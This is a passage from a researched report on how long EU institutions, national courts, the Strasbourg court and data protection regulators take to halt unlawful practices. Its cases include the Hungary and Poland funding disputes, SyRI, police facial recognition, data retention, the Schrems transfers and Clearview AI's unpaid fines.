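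Two other sets of funding rules apply more broadly. The Recovery and Resilience Facility, created after the COVID-19 pandemic, pays each state as it completes agreed reforms, which can include court reforms. The rules on cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions, require states to have arrangements for respecting the Charter of Fundamental Rights in the funded programmes.

The Commission began the conditionality procedure against Hungary on 27 April 2022. The Council suspended about €6.3 billion on 15 December, 232 days later, because of weak controls on corruption and public contracts. The Commission also held back recovery money and other cohesion funds under separate rules. In 2023 Viktor Orbán's government strengthened the independence of the courts, and that December the Commission gave Hungary access to about €10.2 billion. The European Parliament challenged this decision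 in court.

The 2023 reforms suggest that withholding money can lead even an unwilling government to act. But the pressure had limits, as the same government kept its 2021 law on homosexuality and gender transition, and in 2025 used that law to ban Pride marches while billions were still blocked.

The new government moved faster. Wahl records that on 26 May 2026, less than three weeks after Péter Magyar took office, Hungary told the other governments that it wanted to secure about €10.4 billion in blocked funds. Three days later, almost three and a half years after the Council's suspension, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that Hungary could receive €10 billion in recovery money and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds if it made the necessary reforms. Hungary's lower figure may cover only the recovery money.

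The conditions include measures against corruption and protection of fundamental rights, notably academic freedom. By July, Hungary had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. That month, the Commission praised the reforms but still criticised the low number of prosecutions and final judgments for high-level corruption.

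### Whether the EU released Poland's money too early

Some scholars fear that the Commission will repeat in Hungary a mistake it made in Poland. In February 2024, less than three months after Donald Tusk's government replaced PiS, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. The new government had presented a plan to restore judicial independence, but parliament had not yet passed most of the necessary laws. John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, whose 2026 article Wahl summarises, argue that the Commission acted too quickly and should pay only when new laws are in force and authorities apply them. Gábor Spuller, a legal adviser, similarly thinks that in Hungary the Commission should check whether institutions are becoming independent again, not only whether the violations have stopped.

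Later events partly support the critics. In November 2023 the European Court of Human Rights told Poland to correct the systemic problems in its courts, and paused similar cases to give the government time. It extended the pause twice. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it was again examining the cases, which numbered about 1,600, according to its *End of adjournment in Polish "rule-of-law" cases* (2026).

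But holding back the money might not have sped up reform. Tusk's government needed the president's signature for new laws, and the president was an ally of the former governing party. Keeping the funds frozen would have penalised the government for an obstacle it could not remove alone. The Commission could have released the money in stages, paying part for steps the government could take itself and the rest once the laws were in force.

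Other critics say the original conditions were already too weak. Four associations of judges challenged the Council's approval of Poland's recovery plan, arguing that its three conditions on the justice system did not comply with EU law. The General Court dismissed their cases, but Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised in April 2026 that such associations are entitled to bring such cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026).

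### The stalled Article 7 procedure

The Article 7 procedure, in which governments judge one another, has been slower than any of these measures. Four fifths of the member states must agree before the Council can declare even a clear risk of a serious breach. The leaders of all the other states must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists before a government's voting rights can be suspended, so for years Poland and Hungary could protect each other.

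The Commission started the procedure against Poland on 20 December 2017 and withdrew its proposal in May 2024, after a change of government. In those almost six and a half years, the Council never voted on whether there was a clear risk. The procedure against Hungary has been open since 2018. Wahl notes that ministers discussed it again on 16 June 2026, after Orbán's defeat, but did not decide to close it.

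The dispute over judges' retirement allows a direct comparison between this political route and the Court. The Commission recommended that Poland exempt sitting Supreme Court judges from the lower retirement age on the same day that it started the Article 7 procedure, according to the European Commission's *Rule of Law in Poland / Article 7 (1) TEU Reasoned Proposal* (2018). Poland put the law into effect anyway. The Court's order came 303 days after the recommendation, and parliament voted to reverse the change only 33 days later.

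### Why Poland complied faster in some cases

The size of the fine does not explain the differences. Poland reversed the retirement law without a fine, but kept mining at Turów while it owed €500,000 a day. The four disputes all involve one country under the same governing party, so they cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest some reasons for the differences.

One factor is how much the government would lose by complying. Closing the Turów mine would have threatened jobs and electricity supplies. The Disciplinary Chamber let the government's allies put pressure on judges throughout the country. Reinstating 27 Supreme Court judges embarrassed the government but left its other changes to the courts in place. This fits research on infringement cases, which finds that governments resist longest when a breach benefits them politically.

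The total money at stake may matter more than the daily fine. Poland's parliament adopted the law replacing the Disciplinary Chamber on 9 June 2022, eight days after the Commission had approved the country's recovery plan. The plan was worth about €35 billion, more than a hundred times what Poland then owed in fines over the Chamber. Payment depended partly on changes to the disciplinary system, so the fine was not the only reason for the new law. Poland still did not fully comply under both pressures. The wider dispute over its changes to the judiciary ended only with the change of government in 2023, according to European Newsroom.

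The Commission could also ask for a fine earlier. In both the Turów case and the second Disciplinary Chamber case, Poland could disobey the first order for almost four months before a penalty applied. In the logging case, the Court announced a minimum fine in advance, to take effect if Poland disobeyed again. If a first order included such a threat, the government would know the minimum fine from the start, and the Commission would not have to spend months obtaining a second order. The fine would still have to be large enough to deter a government. At €100,000 a day, a year of disobedience would cost €36.5 million, which a national government can easily afford.

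An order against an AI system would in one respect be easier to obey than the order against the Turów mine, because the authorities can switch off software without closing a workplace. But compliance would be harder to check, because the Czech government could see that Turów was still operating, while nobody outside the Hungarian police can see whether an officer is sending photographs to the facial recognition system. In the Disciplinary Chamber cases, the Court gave Poland one month to report what it had done to comply. A written report on facial recognition would be weak evidence unless the order also required the police to record every search and let an independent authority inspect the records.

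## Court challenges brought by individuals and campaign groups

The Court of Justice can order a state to suspend a practice only after the Commission or another government has sued. People affected by the practice can instead ask a national court to suspend it. In two early European cases on algorithms used by public authorities, one about Dutch welfare fraud and one about Welsh police cameras, the claimants won about 22 months after suing. The Dutch government gave up its system, while the Welsh police paused theirs, tested it for bias and resumed using it.

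### From a national court to Luxembourg and back

A claimant who asks a national court to stop a practice can also ask for an interim injunction, which suspends the practice until judgment. In *Factortame* (1990) the Court of Justice held that national judges must be able to suspend a national law to protect rights under EU law, even if their own legal system forbids it.

The conditions for an injunction vary by country, but judges usually compare the harm to each side and ask whether money could repair it later. ACA-Europe's *Overview of the months of December 2025 and January* (2026) describes an Irish case about mussel farming in protected areas. The High Court found that the farmers would suffer substantial losses while waiting for judgment and that compensation would not be enough. It also noted a lack of evidence that the farming was gradually increasing the risk to the sites. A person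 scanned by a police camera can also argue that compensation would not be enough, but may struggle to show how serious the harm is.

A preliminary reference to the Court of Justice delays the case further, by 16.9 months on average in 2025. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed normally has to refer an unclear question of EU law, unless the Court of Justice has already answered it. The claimant can suggest a reference but cannot insist on one. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so the national judge still has to apply the answer to the facts, and the losing side may then appeal.

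### Who can use the urgent procedure

The urgent preliminary ruling procedure took only 3.4 months on average in 2025, but it is limited mainly to borders, asylum, immigration, and cooperation between courts and police forces. The national court normally has to request it. It is meant for cases such as detention, where a delay of more than a year could make the ruling useless.

The Court of Justice of the European Union granted 28 such requests between 2021 and 2025 and refused 67. About half of all requests concerned borders, asylum and immigration. The GDPR and the AI Act have a different basis in the treaties, so a question about either would normally qualify only if it arose in, for example, an asylum case.

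The Court of Justice of the European Union can use its expedited procedure for references from national courts on any subject, and references handled this way took 7.4 months in 2025. But the Court granted only 15 requests for the procedure in five years, across all types of case, and refused 159. In 2025 it received requests for either the expedited or the urgent procedure in 88 cases, a tenth of all new cases.

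Even the urgent procedure at the EU Court of Justice would have been too slow for the Pride marches in Budapest. Hungary's supreme court ruled on each police ban within eight days. If it had referred a question to the Court of Justice in early June 2025, the answer would probably have come in September, more than two months after the march. Referring the question would have helped the organisers only if the Hungarian judges had also suspended the ban while they waited.

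### The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", searched Dutch government records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had been combining citizens' data from different databases in this way since 2014, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, education and debts.

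Municipalities and national agencies asked the social affairs ministry for a SyRI project, often in a particular neighbourhood. A processing agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of people the model had flagged and passed their records to the ministry for further analysis. The resulting "risk report" meant that a person deserved investigation but did not establish fraud.

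Several campaign groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state on 27 March 2018 over SyRI, a system for detecting fraud, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI too hard to understand and check. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the government had refused to give meaningful information about how the system produced its results, which made it nearly impossible for people to challenge an investigation.

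The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, which removed the system's legal basis. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. This is one of the clearest examples of a lawsuit ending a deployment, but SyRI ended more than five years after it began. Most of that time passed before anyone sued, and the court case took 22 months.

The ruling did not stop the Dutch authorities from pooling data for other purposes. A new law on data sharing took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that work on organised crime, money laundering, and care and safety, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Computable reports that FNV and a council representing benefit claimants, both parties to the SyRI case, feared the law would lead to another scandal like the one over childcare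 benefits, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data protection authority also opposed several drafts. The government says the law contains strict conditions and safeguards, and its purposes differ from SyRI's.

### Live facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in May 2017. Cameras on vans or poles filmed everyone who passed. The software compared a template of each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and scored each comparison for similarity. If a score exceeded a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to stop the person. The software immediately deleted the templates of people whose scores did not exceed the threshold.

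South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Nearly all belonged to people the police had no reason to look for. On 21 December 2017, eight hours of scanning in a Cardiff shopping street produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and led to two arrests.

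Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had caught him that day and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The force could not check this, but it accepted his account for practical reasons. If it had disputed the account, Bridges might have struggled to prove that the software had processed his face, because the immediate deletion that protects people's privacy also destroys evidence they may need in court.

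Bridges sued on 3 October 2018, asking for damages and for declarations that the practice was unlawful. The High Court rejected his claim in September 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds on 11 August 2020. It found that the rules left police officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court rejected the argument that the two deployments had been disproportionate.

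The Court of Appeal made three declarations but did not order the police to stop using facial recognition. The force paused its use anyway and did not appeal. *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, a note from 5 Essex Chambers, whose barristers represented the force, described the judgment as showing what the police had to change to continue.

The force announced new trial deployments 19 months later (Jacques, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, 2022). It announced a full return in April 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory, which tests measurement technology, found that the system could run without bias at certain settings (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras after report finds*, 2023). Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, replied that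 the police should not use software that discriminates at other settings. It also objected to the error rate of one wrong alert per 6,000 people.

The judges had objected to missing rules and checks, not to facial recognition itself, so returning to it did not necessarily disobey the ruling. An operator can fix such defects and resume. To end a deployment permanently, a claimant usually has to show that it would be unlawful even with better rules, and Bridges lost on the ground closest to that argument.

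### The 2026 ruling on the London police

The Metropolitan Police in London also used live facial recognition. On 23 February 2024 its cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a claim that year.

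The police adopted a new policy on 11 September 2024, and the claimants challenged only that version. The court therefore did not decide whether the policy in force when officers stopped Thompson was lawful. Public authorities can change their rules during a case, just as companies can replace an AI model, and claimants must then choose whether to challenge the old practice or the current one.

In the High Court of Justice's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two judges upheld the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy on 21 April. The policy allows the police to use the technology in crime hotspots and areas where people have gone missing, for security operations such as those at major events, and where they have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers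 to authorise each deployment. The judges found that the policy corrected the faults identified in *Bridges*.

The claimants argued that the police could still place cameras across large parts of London. The court refused to consider their expert reports on the policy's geographical reach and on how well the technology worked, because the reports did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. It also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, saying she had acted as an advocate.

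The ruling is narrow because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had breached their equality duties. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this framing left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown out* (Starkey, 2026).

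Deployment has since expanded. During a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in the Croydon district, more than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 officers were also testing handheld facial recognition in November.

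The United Kingdom has left the EU, and the AI Act does not apply to its police. The case still matters for EU countries because the judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member state.

### The separate path to Strasbourg

Someone who loses in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, normally within four months of the final national decision. If the national courts offer no effective remedy, the person doesn't have to try them first. The European Court has also relaxed its requirement that applicants show they were personally affected. In *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), it allowed a journalist to challenge secret phone surveillance without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. That approach could help people who suspect that an authority is using a hidden algorithm on them.

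Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights can wait a long time. The court had 53,450 pending applications at the end of 2025, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Nearly half were awaiting a first examination by a panel of judges. The court gives priority to cases involving issues such as risks to life, torture and unlawful detention, and most privacy complaints rank below these. It reduced the backlog in the next category from nearly 18,000 applications in January 2021 to about 6,650 in January 2026. It also speeds up a small number of applications that raise important issues for society.

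A campaign group's complaint can take even longer than an ordinary case. Big Brother Watch and others complained about Britain's bulk interception of communications in September 2013, and the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment in May 2021, finding violations of the rights to privacy and free expression. By then the British parliament had replaced the law they challenged.

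### Facial recognition of a protester in Moscow

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration with an object.

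Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2020. The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied that it had used facial recognition. In *Glukhin v Russia*, on 4 July 2023, the court concluded that it had, partly because the police had found him so quickly. The judges inferred that the police had used the technology first to identify him from the pictures and then to locate him in the metro.

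The court found violations of privacy and freedom of expression and awarded €9,800 in compensation. Russian law set almost no limits on when the police could use facial recognition, and Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody. The reasoning would be useful in a case against Hungary, where the police can also use the technology for petty offences at demonstrations.

The judgment did not stop the practice. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, and a Russian law barred the authorities from carrying out Strasbourg judgments that took effect after 15 March that year.

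| | SyRI | Bridges | Glukhin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the practice | 2014 | May 2017 | August 2019 (use against Glukhin) |
| First formal step by the claimant | March 2018 | October 2018 | January 2020 (Strasbourg) |
| First ruling against the practice | February 2020 | August 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final ruling | February 2020, not appealed | August 2020, not appealed | October 2023, when the judgment became final |
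| End of the practice | 2020 | Paused in 2020, trials from 2022, full return in 2023 | No known end |
| Claim to successful ruling | 22 months | 22 months | 41 months |

These three cases are too few for a reliable average, and they leave out claimants who lost or gave up. The time to a ruling is also a poor guide to what happens next, since rulings that took 22 months led to a permanent stop in the Netherlands but a temporary one in Wales. If the complaint that the Pride organiser Géza Buzás-Hábel filed in January 2026 takes as long as Glukhin's, the Strasbourg judgment will come in about June 2029.

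### How often Strasbourg grants interim measures

Under Rule 39, the Strasbourg court can tell a government to do or not do something while a case is pending, but only if the applicant faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. In 2025 the court decided 2,701 requests and granted 222, or 8 per cent. But 1,984 of the requests fell outside the scope of the rule, and the court granted 31 per cent of the remaining 717.

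Most successful applicants were trying to avoid removal from a country or get help at its border. Of the 222 grants of interim measures, 149 concerned borders and 38 concerned expulsion or extradition, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Interim measures accepted*. Most of the others concerned detention, medical care or living conditions. The Greek Council for Refugees' *GCR Informational Note* (2026) reports that the court granted interim measures in all 121 applications the organisation had filed for refugees in Greece since March 2022.

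The totals depend heavily on events in a few countries. In 2023, 91 per cent of the interim measures granted by the European Court of Human Rights concerned immigration issues in Belgium, according to Strasbourg Observers (2024). Grants against Belgium fell from 1,297 in 2023 to 4 in 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, *Rule 39 requests listed by respondent State processed by the Court*). In one week of May 2026, the court received 76 requests from all countries and granted none (European Court of Human Rights, *Interim Measures*, 2026).

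The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have granted any interim measures over surveillance in 2025. The court's statistics have no category for it, and only six grants fall under "other". One of these was probably an April 2025 order for Serbia not to use sonic weapons on crowds. Such weapons can injure people, whereas a camera usually harms privacy or discourages protest. A claim based on political rights alone may not be enough either. In January 2025 the judges unanimously refused an interim measure to Călin Georgescu, a Romanian presidential candidate, after Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the election, according to PILA's *ECtHR unanimously rules not to impose any interim measures in case concerning* (2025).

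A national court is a much better place than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg to seek an urgent order to stop an AI system. The strongest requests in Strasbourg would concern systems that lead directly to physical danger, such as an algorithm that helps decide whom to deport.

### Data retention after the 2014 ruling

In 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to store everyone's call and message records for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued the Irish authorities that August. The Irish High Court did not send its questions to the EU's Court of Justice until 2012. The Court of Justice took 22 months to rule, and annulled the directive on 8 April 2014, more than seven and a half years after the lawsuit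 began.

The ruling removed the EU's requirement to store the data but not the national laws that governments had passed to meet it, so claimants had to challenge those laws country by country. The Swedish company Tele2 stopped storing the data within a week of the ruling, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. Tele2 sued, and in December 2016 the Court of Justice held that EU law also prohibits national laws requiring general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime.

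Many governments still kept or rewrote their laws. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the country's law in 2015, and parliament passed a new one in 2016. The court annulled that law in 2021, and parliament passed another in 2022. Ireland used its 2011 law until a replacement took effect in June 2023, more than nine years after an Irish group won the original case.

Some later retention was lawful. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court accepted that a state can order general retention for a limited period if it faces a serious threat to national security. It also allowed some storage of internet addresses to fight serious crime. France has since relied on the security exception and renewed its retention order every year. Governments argue that investigators cannot know in advance who will commit a crime, so they need old records. The Court repeatedly rejected this argument for ordinary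 crime, but governments kept trying new versions of the same policy.

In Germany, a new law would have required companies to store data from 1 July 2017. SpaceNet, an internet provider in Munich, asked for an interim injunction, and a court in Münster granted it on 22 June. The order protected only SpaceNet, but six days later the federal regulator announced it would not enforce the duty against anyone until the main case was over.

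That case took another six years. The Federal Administrative Court referred it to the EU Court of Justice in 2019, received an answer in September 2022 and ruled against the law in August 2023. The main case was no faster than many others in this field, but the general duty to store data never took practical effect during it, because the judges had acted before companies had to comply. Courts may be more reluctant to stop a system that the police already rely on.

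### The Schrems cases on data transfers

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection authority in June 2013 about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed how American agencies obtained data from internet companies. EU law allows such transfers if the receiving country protects the data about as well as the EU does. The Commission had accepted a scheme called Safe Harbour as sufficient protection, and the authority refused to investigate.

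Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. The dispute then went to Luxembourg twice:

| Date | Step | Years since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2013 | Schrems complains to the Irish authority | – |
| 18 June 2014 | Irish High Court decides to refer the case | 1.0 |
| 6 October 2015 | Court of Justice annuls Safe Harbour | 2.3 |
| 12 July 2016 | Commission approves a replacement, Privacy Shield | 3.0 |
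| 4 May 2018 | Irish High Court makes a second reference | 4.9 |
| 16 July 2020 | Court of Justice annuls Privacy Shield | 7.1 |
| 12 May 2023 | Irish authority fines Meta €1.2 billion | 9.9 |
| 10 July 2023 | Commission approves the Data Privacy Framework | 10.0 |
| 3 September 2025 | General Court upholds the framework | 12.2 |

Schrems won both times in Luxembourg, but Facebook continued the transfers. After the first judgment it relied on standard contractual clauses, model terms that oblige the recipient to protect the data. The Court upheld these clauses in 2020, but said that companies and regulators must stop transfers if the other country's law prevents the recipient from complying with them. The Irish authority then opened an inquiry into Facebook, and the company obtained a court order that paused the inquiry for about eight months, which shows that interim relief can also prolong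 a practice.

In May 2023 the authority found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had been transferring data unlawfully since the July 2020 judgment. It had not originally proposed a fine, but other European authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit required one. The fine was then the largest under the GDPR. The authority also gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers. Before that deadline passed, the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers, so they never stopped.

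Meta reported about 255 million monthly Facebook users in the EU for late 2022. If that number is roughly right for the whole period, the almost 34 months between the 2020 judgment and the fine amount to about 8.6 billion account-months of exposure. This counts everyone whose data Meta could transfer. The number of people whose data an American agency read is probably far smaller.

The lawsuits changed the conditions for transferring data to the United States. The United States limited its agencies' access to data from Europe and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without a court's prior approval. The EU's General Court rejected both arguments in September 2025. It assessed American law as it stood in July 2023,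 so it did not decide whether later changes under President Donald Trump had weakened the protections. It said the Commission has to monitor such changes and can suspend or amend its approval of the transfers.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Appeals took 15.1 months on average that year. At that pace, a ruling would come in early 2027, about three and a half years after companies began using the framework.

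## How long regulators take to reach a final decision against a company

A complaint to a data protection authority is free, and the authority can demand documents that a claimant in court might never see, but a decision can take longer than a lawsuit. French campaigners complained about LinkedIn in May 2018, and the Irish authority decided the case in October 2024. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands decided much faster against Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people from photographs, but Clearview ignored their orders and had paid none of their fines by April 2025.

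### The steps under the GDPR

People usually complain to the authority in their own country, which has three months to tell them how the complaint is progressing. Cross-border cases go to the lead authority, which for Uber is the Dutch one because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without properly informing the drivers, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*).

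The lead authority investigates, hears the company and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority accepts their objections, it revises the draft, and the others have two weeks to check the new version. If it rejects the objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit. The board normally has one or two months to issue a binding decision, and the lead authority then has a month to issue the final one. The company can appeal to a national court.

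The GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation, and this is where most of the time goes. No EU body appears to publish a regular average for cross-border cases, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads on many of the largest technology companies, announces the main dates in its big cases:

| Case | Complaint or start of inquiry | Draft decision | Final decision | Months before draft | Months after draft |
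|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | May 2018 | July 2024 | October 2024 | 74 | 3 |
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | December 2020 | August 2021 | 24 | 8 |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | December 2021 | September 2022 | 15 | 9 |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | February 2025 | April 2025 | 41 | 2 |

Other authorities objected to the WhatsApp and Instagram drafts but not to the other two. In this small group, a dispute between regulators added about half a year, while the length of the investigation varied by almost five years. These are large cases that ended in fines, so an ordinary complaint may take much less time.

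The objections also raised the fine. The Irish authority had proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the board told it to reconsider. The final fine was €225 million, as Euronews' *Ireland fines WhatsApp €225m for breaking EU data protection rules* (2021) reports. Irish fines have remained large since. In September 2026 the authority fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

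### Five countries against Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs of faces from social networks, news sites and other public web pages. Its software turns each face into a biometric template. A customer who uploads a picture of someone gets matching photographs with links to their source pages. The company sells this service mainly to police forces. Few people knew about it until the New York Times reported on it in January 2020.

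Clearview has no office in the EU, so it has no lead authority. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, explained in *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) that each national authority can then act on its own territory. This saves the time authorities would otherwise spend agreeing on a draft decision. But each order protects people in only one country, so regulators elsewhere have to repeat the work.

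Campaign groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview AI in France, Italy, Greece, Austria and the United Kingdom on 27 May 2021, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The French authority already had complaints from the previous year. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority opened its own investigation on 6 March 2023.

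| Country | Counting from | Decision and fine | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Complaint, 27 May 2021 | 10 February 2022, €20 million | 8.5 |
| Greece | Complaint, 27 May 2021 | 13 July 2022, €20 million | 13.5 |
| France | First complaints, May 2020 | 17 October 2022, €20 million | 29 |
| Netherlands | Start of investigation, 6 March 2023 | 16 May 2024, €30.5 million | 14 |

The Italian figure is somewhat too short, because the authority had begun its own proceedings after press reports, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). The Dutch authority did not announce its decision until September 2024. Austria's authority found Clearview's practices illegal in May 2023 but did not impose a fine or a general ban.

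All four fining authorities found that Clearview had no legal ground for using the data, and ordered it to stop. The Italian authority banned further collection and told the company to erase the data of people in Italy. The Greek decision was much the same (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). The Dutch authority attached penalties totalling up to €5.1 million to four orders, on top of the fine (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*).

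The French case shows how little a regulator can do when a company stops answering. In October 2020 the CNIL sent Clearview a questionnaire, and the company answered only a small part of it. On 26 November 2021 the CNIL ordered it to comply with the GDPR within two months. Clearview did not reply to the order or to two reminders. It did not contest the report recommending a sanction, and it sent nobody to the hearing on 13 October 2022. Four days later the CNIL fined it and gave it two more months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. In April 2023, having received no proof of compliance, the CNIL imposed a penalty of €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). This penalty equals 52 days at the daily rate.

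### Unpaid fines and undeleted photographs

The four fines and the French penalty come to €95.7 million. Clearview had not paid any of it by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia. The fines were still unenforced in June 2026, when Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* put the total at €107 million, including the United Kingdom's fine. Clearview had still not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

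The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The foreign ministry sent it to the consulate in New York, where the company has its legal address. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, the consulate recorded that nobody had come to collect the decision. The Greek tax authority told Solomon that it has trouble collecting such fines in countries that have no agreement with Greece, and the United States has none. One Greek official said that the regulator had never expected the money and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

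Italy has tried a slower route, asking the US Federal Trade Commission to help its regulator formally notify Clearview. An American judge might then order the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. At that time, three years after the decision, Italians' data was still on the company's servers.

Clearview does not seem to have deleted Europeans' data elsewhere either. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that deletion is impossible because a photograph does not reveal whether someone lives in France. This is a weak defence, because the company chose to collect the photographs without checking. In a separate case, it told the Hamburg data protection authority that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove some individual records.

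The enforcement delay in this case is therefore still growing. The CNIL estimated that the database could affect several million people in France. If it affected three million throughout, the 41 months between the French order and Solomon's investigation add 123 million person-months of exposure. Faster investigations would have changed little, because the company continued after each decision.

A company with offices in Europe is in a weaker position because the authorities can seize its assets there, but it can still postpone payment by appealing. Ireland's data protection authority cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or dealt with the company's appeal.

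### Customers, managers and criminal law

Some regulators have turned to organisations they can reach more easily. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk heavy fines if they use Clearview. This may partly explain the company's absence from the European market, although it says it has no customers in the EU. The warning does not stop American police from looking up a Dutch person's face.

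The Dutch authority also investigated whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. It argued that the company had continued deliberately, knowing that other regulators had punished it, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). The authority does not appear to have fined the directors personally.

In October 2025 noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations a crime, and prosecutors can use cross-border procedures that a data protection authority lacks. A manager who travelled to Europe might then risk arrest. Prosecutors do not seem to have charged anyone so far.

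The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has appealed. The British regulator fined it £7.55 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal annulled the fine and the order, finding that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely disagreed in October 2025 and held that British data protection law applies to the company. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

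The main question is whether the law covers a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour, or helps its customers do so, when those customers are foreign police and security agencies. The GDPR uses the same words, so the British ruling may influence European courts, though it would not bind them. Even if the regulator wins, it would only restore its 2022 order and would still have to enforce it in the United States.

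### The Commission's case against X

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission investigates the largest platforms itself, which avoids the problem of the lead authority. It usually asks the company for information before opening formal proceedings. If it suspects a breach, it sends preliminary findings, and the company can inspect the file and reply. The company can also offer binding commitments to end the case. Otherwise, the Commission may issue a non-compliance decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's General Court. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the proceedings.

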